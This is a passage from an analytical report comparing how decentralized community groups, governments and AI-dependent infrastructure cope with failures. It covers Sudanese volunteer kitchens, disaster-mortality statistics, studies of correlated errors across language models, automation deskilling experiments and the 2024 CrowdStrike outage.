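*Sudans frivillige har klart seg gjennom både krig og store pengekutt* (Tjørhom, 2026) describes how Sudan's volunteer movement has survived both the war and the funding cuts. But a neighborhood can still go hungry while the movement survives. In August 2026, every community kitchen in southern Khartoum had stopped, affecting 50,000 families, according to allAfrica's *Sudan: 'Takaya' Community Kitchen Closures Threaten 50,000 Families in Sudan Capital* (2026). The army had retaken the area, and the charities that supported the kitchens had lost their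 foreign funding. Many of these kitchens belonged to charities rather than the response rooms, but they relied on similar donors.

As the rooms have grown, disputes have arisen over who makes decisions. In November 2023 the rooms created a national coordination council, largely because donors wanted one body to deal with. Mohamed, who interviewed 15 volunteers and aid workers, found that its charter gives Khartoum seven seats and every other state one, so the five states of Darfur, where some of the worst suffering has occurred, have five between them. Women's Response Rooms have no seat and have received about 5% of the money. Africa Intelligence's *Fractures within Emergency Response Rooms threaten humanitarian aid flows* (2026) reports that by June 2026 rivalries between local volunteers and the central platform were threatening the funding.

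A polycentric system needs shared rules, and in Sudan the dispute is over who writes them. A council would mean that none of the several hundred emergency response rooms has to satisfy foreign auditors alone, but it may also let people in Khartoum set priorities for volunteers in Darfur.

### What the survivors shared

Trust between people who knew each other replaced many of the checks that a state normally enforces. A Somali transfer agent answered to relatives, and a Sudanese volunteer spends donors' money in front of neighbors. This trust spreads slowly and often stops at the edge of a clan or neighborhood, so a newly displaced family may know nobody who can vouch for it. Lebanon's generator operators needed less trust because they could disconnect anyone who did not pay.

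Local people could run and repair simple tools such as a diesel engine, a cooking pot or a list of names and sums. Phone payments were less simple than they looked because they depend on masts, servers and a bank's software, and a fault in any of these can stop hundreds of kitchens. Somalis now make many everyday payments by phone too, so a software failure there could do more damage than in the 1990s, when customers collected cash from an agent.

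Most of these arrangements also relied on income from places that still functioned. Somali families received money from relatives abroad, Sudanese kitchens received it from donors, and many Lebanese pay for generators with money from family overseas. A fault in shared AI models or software that stopped payments in many countries at once could cut off this income, because the sender's bank might fail on the same day as the recipient's.

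Because these organizations were small, people could start quickly, and many mistakes stayed local, as polycentric theory predicts. But small organizations also have small reserves. Survivor bias is likely here too, because the record largely omits those that closed after a few weeks.

### What they seldom supplied

None of these groups built or ran a national high-voltage grid. Companies in Mogadishu sold electricity over their own local networks, and Lebanese operators rarely reached beyond a few streets. A transmission line crosses many territories, and anyone along the route can cut it or demand a fee. A grid also needs a central operator, and EDL still did that job in Lebanon, though badly.

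Disease control was another gap. Private clinics have little reason to vaccinate everyone because they can't charge the neighbors a vaccinated child protects. In 2005, only 40% of young Somali children were vaccinated against measles, far below the roughly 95% coverage needed to stop outbreaks. In Sudan, volunteers could give rehydration salts to people with cholera, but they depended on UN agencies for vaccines. The epidemic that began there in 2024 reached more than 100,000 suspected cases within about a year.

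People without money, relatives or armed allies had little protection. Courts financed by merchants had reason to protect the market first. Xeer, Somali customary law, set lower compensation for killing a woman than for killing a man. Sudan's volunteers could lead people out of a besieged district but could not stop the shelling.

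## Statistical comparisons of communities and governments

Accounts of Sudanese kitchens and Somali courts show how people replaced a missing service, but not how often such efforts succeed. Statistical studies can come closer to answering that question. A researcher who lists every town on a coast before looking at the results will include the towns that did badly, which reduces survivor bias. Researchers can also estimate how much a factor mattered by comparing many places.

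These comparisons can mislead. Wealthy towns tend to have strong buildings as well as active clubs, so researchers may credit the clubs with lives the buildings saved. A town may lose few people because the wave that reached it was low. Governments count deaths differently, and one that hides them will look safer than it is. Causation can also run backward, as when neighbors who rebuild together become friends.

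Researchers mostly use regression to adjust for differences in wealth and hazard strength. It estimates how an outcome varies with one factor among places that are alike on the other measured factors, so it can't adjust for a factor that nobody measured.

### Social ties and recovery

Social capital means the ties, trust and habits of cooperation that people can draw on in need. Bonding ties join people who are close or alike, such as relatives or members of one congregation. Bridging ties join people from different groups, and linking ties connect residents with people in authority, such as an official who controls relief money. In *Social Capital in Post Disaster Recovery*, Aldrich describes several ways ties help. They make it easier to act together, serve as informal insurance when neighbors lend one another tools or a spare room, and can affect whether people leave or stay and speak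 up.

The earthquake that struck the Kobe region of Japan in January 1995 killed 6,434 people. Aldrich (2011), in *The power of people*, studied how well each of Kobe's nine wards regained its population, and measured social capital by the number of nonprofit organizations founded per resident in each ward. After controlling for damage, population density, economic conditions and inequality, Aldrich found that social capital was the strongest predictor of repopulation. Nine wards is a tiny sample, though, even with many years of data. Shimada (2014) used separate data on Kobe and found that bonding and bridging ties both mattered for employment.

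Reverse causation is plausible in Kobe because a ward whose residents have returned has more people who can found a nonprofit. *Natural disasters and social capital formation* (Yamamura, 2013) studied how the earthquake affected people's investment in social ties.

After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, caste councils in some fishing villages in Tamil Nadu, India, gave relief workers prepared lists of casualties, damage and needs. *The Externalities of Strong Social Capital* (Aldrich 2011) found that strong ties helped members of hamlet and parish councils act together, recover faster and reach aid organizations. The same ties made recovery harder for women, migrants, Muslims and Dalits (the group ranked lowest by the caste system). The study was qualitative, so it had no statistical controls and did not estimate the size of either effect.

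Jordan, Javernick-Will and Tierney (2016), in *Post-Tsunami Recovery in Tamil Nadu, India*, identified several paths to recovery. All of them required strong access to government resources and good coordination among recovery agencies, so close ties within a village were not enough on their own.

The tsunami of March 11, 2011, killed nobody in some municipalities of northeastern Japan and a tenth of the residents in others. *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami* (Aldrich and Sawada, 2015) compares all 133 municipalities on the region's Pacific side. Aldrich and Sawada used low crime rates as a sign of social capital, or strong ties among residents, and also had data on tsunami height, demography, infrastructure and politics. They found that tsunami height, social capital and support for the party that had long governed Japan all strongly influenced death rates.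 Few studies measure the strength of the hazard so directly. The crime rate is a less convincing measure of social ties, because it also varies with poverty and the size of a town.

Ye and Aldrich (2019) repeated the analysis for individual neighborhoods. Stronger ties went with lower death rates only among people over 65, and communities with wealthier and better-educated residents saw no benefit. This makes sense if ties saved lives mainly because neighbors helped old people reach high ground. The finding also means an average for a whole town can hide who benefits.

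Researchers know less about which kind of social tie matters at which stage of a disaster. In *Social capital and community resilience in disaster contexts*, Duque Monsalve, Valencia Londoño and colleagues (2026) still call this a gap and try to narrow it by comparing three Colombian communities at risk of floods.

### Neighborhoods that kept trailers out

After Hurricane Katrina, officials needed sites for thousands of trailers to house people who had lost their homes. Most residents agreed that New Orleans needed the trailers, but many wanted them somewhere else. Half of Louisiana's 64 parishes banned new group sites. In the Algiers section of the city, residents formed chains of people and vehicles to block federal workers' equipment.

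Aldrich and Crook (2008), in *Strong Civil Society as a Double-Edged Sword*, counted the trailers that officials had approved for each of 114 zip codes in and around New Orleans. The counts averaged 465 and ranged from 3 to 3,787. They measured social ties by turnout in the 2004 presidential election, since people who vote are more likely to join local organizations. Their model controls for flood damage, race, education, unemployment, house prices, area, population density and whether the zip code was in the city.

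Aldrich and Crook's estimate implies that ten percentage points more turnout went with 41% fewer trailers (95% interval 21% to 56%), other things being equal. In their own, more dramatic illustration, a zip code with 30% turnout would get as many as 1,200 trailers and one with close to 80% would get fewer than 100. Both turnout levels lie outside their data, which ranged from 39% to 77%.

The study can't show whether officials avoided organized areas on purpose. Its final model also omits income, so high turnout may partly reflect wealth that house prices and education don't capture. Areas where the nonwhite share of residents was ten percentage points higher also had about 15% more trailers.

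Social capital can therefore speed up one neighborhood's recovery while slowing the city's. Broadmoor's residents relied on the same ability to organize when they kept their neighborhood from becoming parkland. If a long outage left a city short of generators, well-organized districts might get them first even if other districts needed them more.

### How wealth can mislead

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared dozens of countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Kahn estimated that if income per person in a country of 100 million people rose from $2,000 to $14,000, annual disaster deaths would fall from about 943 to 179. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. *Earthquake fatalities* (Anbarci, Escaleras and Register, 2005) controlled for each earthquake's destructive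 power and still found that low income and inequality increased the death toll. The researchers attributed this to a failure to act collectively, for instance to adopt and enforce building codes.

Wealth matters so much that it can make an unrelated or even harmful feature of government look protective. In an invented example, 200 countries face identical storms. Half are rich and build well, and most of the rich ones are decentralized. Decentralization itself raises deaths by a fifth.

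| Invented countries | Decentralized | Deaths per 100,000 people | Centralized | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 80 | 1.2 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Poor | 20 | 12.0 | 80 | 10.0 |
| All (average country) | 100 | 3.4 | 100 | 8.2 |

Decentralization increases deaths in both rich and poor countries, but the bottom row makes it appear to cut them by 59%. The decentralized average is low only because 80 of the 100 decentralized countries are rich. Analyzing rich and poor countries separately removes this error.

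Real studies control for income, but income may not capture everything that matters. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) argues that a government that struggles to raise taxes or complete public projects leaves people more exposed to extreme weather. Two countries with the same income can differ a good deal in their ability to do these things. Controlling for income can also hide part of the benefit of good government, if good government makes a country richer and that wealth saves lives.

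### Do decentralized countries lose fewer people?

Polycentric theory predicts that local governments will use local knowledge, so countries that give them more to spend might lose fewer people in disasters. *Fiscal decentralization and natural hazard risks* (Escaleras and Register, 2010) tested this with data on earthquakes, floods, landslides, volcanoes and windstorms in 79 countries from 1972 to 2000. It measured decentralization by the share of all government spending that regional and local governments control, which averaged 23%. The controls included income, population, elevation, democracy and how often disasters struck.

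The table converts their estimates into the change in the death rate that goes with a share ten percentage points higher.

| Sample and method | Country-years | Difference in death rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, simple regression | 566 | 10% lower | Only at the 10% level |
| All countries, using legal origins | 552 | 21% lower | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Developing countries, using legal origins | 347 | 71% lower | Yes, at the 1% level |
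| Developed countries, using legal origins | 205 | 6% lower | No |

The last three rows use a method meant to deal with reverse causation. Escaleras and Register first predicted each country's decentralization from the origin of its legal system, such as English or French law, and then related deaths to the predicted level. The method works if legal origin affects deaths only through decentralization, which is a strong assumption because a legal tradition might also affect how strictly officials enforce building rules.

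The figure for developing countries is hard to believe as a direct effect of budget shares. Most of that spending has nothing to do with disasters, and the model includes no measure of each earthquake's or storm's strength. Escaleras and Register also could not compare each country with itself over time, since 12 of the 79 appear only once. They write that ethnically divided countries have higher death rates, but their estimates for that control variable have the opposite sign.

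Skidmore and Toya (2013), in *Natural Disaster Impacts and Fiscal Decentralization*, also found fewer deaths in decentralized countries, using data for 1970 to 2005. This agreement is weaker support than it appears because the two teams used the same data and similar models, as Goodspeed (2013) points out in *Decentralization and Natural Disasters*, a survey of this research. Skidmore and Toya also analyzed eight countries using a method that removes fixed differences between them, and got much the same result. Goodspeed still could not tell whether the relationship was causal. Regional governments with equal budgets may have very different powers, and deaths may be low in some decentralized countries because the central government steps in to help.

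*Government decentralization and disaster impact*, an exploratory study, tested fiscal, administrative and political decentralization together. Of the three, only fiscal decentralization was significantly related to the number of people affected by disasters.

Other studies found the opposite, or no effect. Philippine provinces that raised more of their own revenue suffered more human losses from typhoons, earthquakes and floods between 2017 and 2021. This could be another case of confounding, if the provinces with the most revenue also have the most people in the path of storms. Across 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008, year-to-year changes in a country's income or institutions showed no direct effect on deaths. However, institutions change slowly, so yearly changes may be too small to reveal an effect.

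A newer study, *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025), measures the hazard much better. It covers 2,225 floods from 2000 to 2018, counting a flood that crossed a border once for each country. It accounts for how severe each flood was, how long it lasted and how many people were in its path. It also tests whether a model built on floods up to 2014 could predict deaths in later ones.

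Armed conflict was the most consistent predictor of flood deaths. Countries with accountable and effective governments also tended to have fewer deaths, but the average effects were modest, and which measures of government mattered most depended on the details of the model. In *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (2025), the same researchers estimate that average flood mortality would fall by nearly half if every country had New Zealand's level of democracy, institutional quality and peace. They advise caution with this figure because no country could acquire New Zealand's politics and leave everything else unchanged. The study supports the value of peace and capable government, but it doesn't address whether power should be central or local.

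### Failures without a geographic boundary

Almost all these data come from hazards that affect only some places. Escaleras and Register give this as a reason to expect local governments to do well, because hazards differ by region and local governments know their own best. A faulty update to widely used software isn't specific to any region, so local knowledge of floods or earthquakes gives no advantage in dealing with it.

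Economic theories of disaster relief rely on the same boundary. Goodspeed notes that they have generally assumed that disasters in different regions are independent, which lets regions share the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two regions each have a 10% chance of losing $100 million in a year and agree to split any loss. If disasters strike them independently, there is a 1% chance that each pays the full $100 million and an 18% chance that each pays $50 million. If a single cause always strikes both, each has a 10% chance of paying the full amount, the same as without the agreement.

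Goodspeed's survey also describes how the promise of national relief can lead regions to spend too little on protection, because a levee partly benefits taxpayers elsewhere who would have paid for the damage. By the same logic, a city that expects the state to send technicians has less reason to train its own staff to operate the valves, even though every city may need those technicians at once.

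The findings on social ties probably apply in part to failures of AI-dependent infrastructure. Neighbors could still check on old people during a long power or water outage, whatever caused it. Linking ties would still help a town get scarce supplies, but social ties of any kind would not repair a payment network.

A shared software failure would also be harder to study statistically. If every water utility in a country ran the same model, researchers would have no unaffected utilities for comparison, though they could still compare how fast each one recovered. If only some utilities used the model, researchers would need to group them by supplier instead of by region, and to know which suppliers depended on the same underlying model.

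## Experiments on shared AI errors and on taking over from automation

Researchers can use experiments to create failures instead of studying only those that happen in real outages. They can ask dozens of AI models the same questions, take automation away from people who rely on it, or restrict who may talk to whom in a group solving a problem.

### Measuring agreement above chance

*The Delegation Dilemma* left open whether separate decision centers that rely on AI models would make the same mistakes. Counting how often two models agree can't settle this, because they agree whenever both are right. For example, if two models each answer eight of ten questions correctly, they agree on at least six, even if they never make the same mistake.

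| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |

The models match on eight questions: seven that both got right, and question 7, which both got wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would match on 68%. Agreement above chance is

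(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A value of 0 means the models overlap no more than independent models would, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting only identical answers as agreement, because comparing two models' different wrong answers to question 7 can still expose the mistakes. If each question has four options, two wrong answers match by chance a third of the time, and expected agreement falls to 65.3%. The result is then 0.42 if both models chose the same wrong answer to question 7, and 0.13 if they chose different ones. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

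### Different models, same mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. On two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which was how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, run by the company Hugging Face and Stanford University, and from 20 models' ratings of how well resumes fitted job descriptions. Models shared errors on all three tasks. Pairs from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers adjusted for company. Both 2025 papers used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so they partly repeat each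 other.

Researchers found the same pattern on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, whether one sentence followed from another. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared the errors that generative models make when sorting texts into categories.

| Study | Models and task | What the researchers counted | Observed | Expected by chance |
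|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349 models, 12,032 exam questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues | 71 models, 14,042 exam questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kohli | Nine models, 1,000 sentence pairs | Items that all nine got wrong | 5.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* | Generative models, text sorting | Errors by either model that both made | 52% | 13% |

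*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the clearest test of newer models. Three models from rival companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. They were right about 92% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), compared with 0.20 among five weaker models.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows what such a correlation means for a backup. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong in a share of cases equal to

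p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models have an 8% error rate and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.56, both would be wrong on 4.8% of cases. The second model would then repeat about 60% of the first one's errors, far above the 1% to 10% typical of well-designed redundant equipment.

Hard questions could explain some of the shared errors, because an accurate model misses only the trickiest cases, and a plausible wrong answer can mislead any model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty. Kohli adjusted for difficulty, measured by how much 100 people disagreed about each item, and found that it explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the errors of weaker models, the correlation among six leading models stayed the same on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.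 Neither adjustment is perfect, since the questions that are hard for people or weak models may not be the ones that are hard for strong models. The cause may not matter much to a water utility, because a rare cold snap is a hard case for every model and is also when the operator most needs an independent opinion.

People also share errors, but apparently less than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. Kohli estimated that nine models gave as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent voters, and that human panels gave as much as 4.0 to 5.8. Kohli's comparison favors people, because it treated the answer that most of the human annotators gave to each item as correct.

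### Large groups of models

Shared error rates for pairs of models aren't enough to determine how often a whole group will fail together, so Chen (2026) measured this directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Sixty-seven models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key could account for a few of them.

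Question format had a large effect on whether all the models failed on the same question. Chen found no question that every model got wrong among 130 multiple-choice science questions, but when 79 such questions were asked without options, every model failed on ten of them. The second result is probably closer to real use, because an operator in an emergency doesn't have four options to choose from.

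Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, around 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, but the gap shows that many people can be rejected by every organization even when organizations choose different models.

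### Choosing models that fail differently

Buying AI models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted hardly changed: it was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them by one method, and 8.4% and 8.9% by another. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different providers as between three of Google's Gemini models.

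Differences in model type and strength helped more. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of much weaker ones was only 0.07. Adding five weak models to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, up from 1.9. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, better than the six strong models (90.0%) but worse than the best three alone (93.3%). In the text-sorting study, generative models shared about 2.2 times as many errors with one another as with RoBERTa, an older kind of model.

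Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of five language models whose answers to unrelated questions differed most in structure. This cut wrong majority answers from 12.7 to 11.4 per 100 questions. Majority voting can still discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

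A utility might therefore get a more independent check from something much simpler than a second language model, such as an alarm that sounds when pressure drops below a set level. However, all these experiments used written questions. Two pump controllers trained on different cities' sensor records might share fewer errors than two language models do, but nobody has measured this on a comparable scale.

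### What happens to operators when automation stops

If the models all fail together, people have to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator then has to do the hardest part of the job with little recent practice.

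Simulator experiments have largely confirmed this. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People who had been relying on it knew less about the situation and took longer to decide. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues (2012) had people run a spacecraft's life-support system in a control-room simulation. While the automated aids worked, they improved performance and reduced workload. But people who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they went back to manual control.

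A 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on people working with automation. More automation improved people's performance in normal operation but worsened it when the automation failed. The harm was greatest once the automation moved from analyzing information to selecting actions. Operators may therefore cope better with losing a model that shows tank levels than one that recommends which valve to close.

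Some skills survive long use of automation better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with progressively less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. By analogy, a water operator who has relied on automation for years may still be able to turn a valve but not know which valve to turn.

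### The Polish colonoscopy study

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen, and across 20 randomized trials this raised the share of examinations that detected an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had used such AI performed on days when it was off.

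Four Polish centers introduced the AI in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
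| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The six-point fall in the detection rate has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop in adenomas per examination could be due to chance, and the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI, so something else could have changed between autumn and winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists time trends, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible explanations, and notes that the data cover one country for a few months. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. A stronger design would also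 have followed similar centers that had not yet introduced the AI.

Rogelberg (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance on AI. Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of practice to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have searched less actively because they were used to the AI marking things for them. If so, a reminder or a few days of practice might restore their performance.

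Other evidence on colonoscopy is mixed. A journal commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes another team's results as reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that studies of everyday practice have also cast doubt on how much the AI helps.

Even if the Polish result is right, hospitals could still benefit from the AI. Suppose a hospital's adenoma detection rate rose by 8.1 percentage points when the AI was on and fell by 6.0 when it was off. The hospital would find adenomas in more patients than it would have without the AI, unless the AI was off for more than 57% of examinations. Hospitals can also usually postpone a colonoscopy until the system is back, while an operator who does 20% worse in the first hour of a water emergency has to respond anyway.

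### Controlled studies of losing AI help

Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI avoid the weakness of a before-and-after comparison. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published one in 2025 with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those who practiced without AI. On a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than the students who had practiced without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI.

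Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with more than 3,500 people on tasks such as writing a performance review. AI improved the work people did with it, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task, which they did alone. People also felt less motivated and more bored once the AI was gone.

In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic reported an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without one. The assistant did not make programmers significantly faster. People who asked it for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code.

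These three studies provide more evidence about people who never learned a task than about people who forgot it. A utility's night shift could include both. Operators who ran the pumps by hand for years before the AI arrived resemble the Polish doctors, while those hired afterward resemble the Turkish students. The second group grows every year, and a refresher course won't help them because they never learned to run the pumps by hand. The experiments also lasted weeks at most, so they can't show how either group would do after five years.

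### Groups that lose information or links

Psychologists began testing central and dispersed communication around 1950. In Harold Leavitt's 1951 experiment, each member of a five-person group got a card with five of six symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. Members could pass notes only along permitted links. In the "wheel", everyone wrote to one central person, and in the "circle", each person wrote to two neighbors. Wheel groups organized faster and made fewer errors, although people in the circle enjoyed the task more.

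Harder tasks reversed the result. In Marvin Shaw's 1964 review, centralized groups were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple problems, but decentralized groups were faster in all 18 comparisons on complex problems. The central person in a wheel can compare five cards easily but becomes overloaded when the problem needs calculation or judgment.

In Leavitt's puzzle, a circle that lost one link would become a chain, another of the patterns he tested, and chain groups could still solve the problem. Losing one link in a wheel would cut off one person and their card. Each card rules out one symbol, so the remaining four cards would leave the group with two possible answers. If the central person dropped out, nobody could exchange information.

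Unclear information had a similar effect. In a 1953 experiment, Josiah Macy, Lee Christie and Duncan Luce replaced the symbols with cloudy marbles whose colors were hard to name. Circle groups gradually agreed on names and made fewer errors, while centralized groups improved much less. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) had groups of 40 people estimate quantities and revise their answers after seeing other people's. In decentralized networks, the average estimate became more accurate. When one person was connected to everyone, the group moved toward that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. An AI model that advises all ten cities is in much the same position as that person.

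Experiments on shared resources more closely resemble rationing a scarce supply. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) gave groups of eight people access to a common fund that paid everyone less if the group overused it.

| What the group could do | Share of the best possible return |
|---|---|
| No communication | 21% |
| One discussion, then none | 55% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% |
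| One discussion, with penalties the group chose | About 90% |

Groups that talked once and then lost contact kept much of the benefit of talking, which is encouraging for cities that agree in advance how to share water or generators. But in experiments by Marco Janssen (2013), people found it harder to make their agreements work when they had limited information about what others were doing.

In these experiments, dispersed groups did better when the problem was complex or the information unclear. The wheel did better on simple, well-defined tasks, which fits the case for having one operator restart a power grid. Researchers usually set the network before the task began and seldom cut links while people were using them.

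### Large exercises

Emergency exercises are less controlled than experiments, but they involve the organizations that would have to respond in a real emergency. NERC, which helped investigate the 2021 Texas outages, has held a grid exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. In 2019, over 7,000 people from more than 500 organizations responded from their own workplaces to simulated cyber and physical attacks. In its reports on these exercises, NERC has repeatedly recommended better information sharing and ways to communicate when the public phone network is down.

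In 2018 the US defense research agency DARPA ran an exercise with real equipment on Plum Island, New York. Utility crews and researchers had to restart a small grid while another team attacked its control systems. Crews could not assume that their screens were accurate, a problem that a tabletop exercise can easily leave out.

Two pandemic exercises exposed problems between levels of government. In Britain's Exercise Cygnus in 2016, local services ran out of capacity and had no joint plans for what to do next. In Crimson Contagion, a 2019 exercise with 12 US states, participants were unsure which federal agency was responsible for what. Covid-19 arrived within months of Crimson Contagion, before officials had fixed many of the problems.

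Exercises are therefore good at finding gaps, but they don't reliably show which way of organizing works best, because every participant faces the same scenario once and there is no comparison group. Organizers also choose what fails, so if the scenario assumes that the backup phones work, the exercise can't reveal that they share a supplier with the ordinary ones.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

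A laboratory volunteer risks a few dollars, while an operator who opens the wrong valve may cut off supply to a hospital. Fear can make people check carefully, but it can also make them freeze or settle on the first explanation that seems to fit. Pilot simulators reproduce some of this pressure, unlike card puzzles.

Most experimental sessions end within a few hours, before anyone is seriously tired. The Mississippi hospital staff worked on paper for nine days, and other hospitals have done so for weeks. Fatigue would make long failures worse than experiments suggest, but practice would make them less severe, since people who struggle in the first hour of manual work may be competent by the third day. Experiments that stop after one session can't show which effect is larger.

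Participants also rarely have a boss. A laboratory subject who doubts the automation can ignore it, but a night operator may need a manager's permission to switch it off and may have to justify the decision afterward if the automation was right. The groups in communication experiments had no budgets, contracts or elected councils, and no member could order another to give up a generator.

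## Software and AI outages from 2024 to 2026

Unlike hurricanes, the large software and AI outages of 2024 to 2026 left buildings, cables and power plants mostly intact. Few began with an error by an AI model.

### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches companies' computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole computer instead of a single program. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sends Falcon small files that describe new attack methods. Many customers had chosen to delay installing new versions of Falcon so that others would find the bugs first, but the delay did not apply to these files.

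On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that made its Falcon security software try to read a 21st item from a list of 20. Windows crashed, restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and computers that were switched off or offline during that time were not affected. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

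*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explains that technicians could not send the repair over the internet because it required direct access to each computer. On encrypted computers they also had to enter a long recovery key, and some organizations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too.

The speed of recovery depended partly on the number of crashed computers per technician. In a hypothetical case where each repair takes 15 minutes, 50 technicians working nonstop could repair 2,000 computers in ten hours but would need more than eight days to repair 40,000. Delta's chief executive said the airline had to reset 40,000 servers by hand.

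Organizations that did not run Falcon on Windows had nothing to repair, and Southwest Airlines kept flying throughout. Among the large US airlines that lost computers, American was close to normal the next day and United took a few days. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its program for matching crews to flights could not catch up with all the changes, so Delta still did not know where its pilots were after its computers were working again. Microsoft and CrowdStrike said that Delta had turned down their help, and Microsoft's lawyer suggested that Delta's systems were older than its rivals'. Delta was threatening to sue both companies, so each side had a reason to blame the other.

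A single outage shows little about an organization. Southwest did best of the airlines that week, but it had done worst in December 2022, when its crew-scheduling system fell behind during a winter storm and it canceled more than 16,000 flights while its competitors recovered. The results differed mainly because different parts failed.

### How the update affected US hospitals

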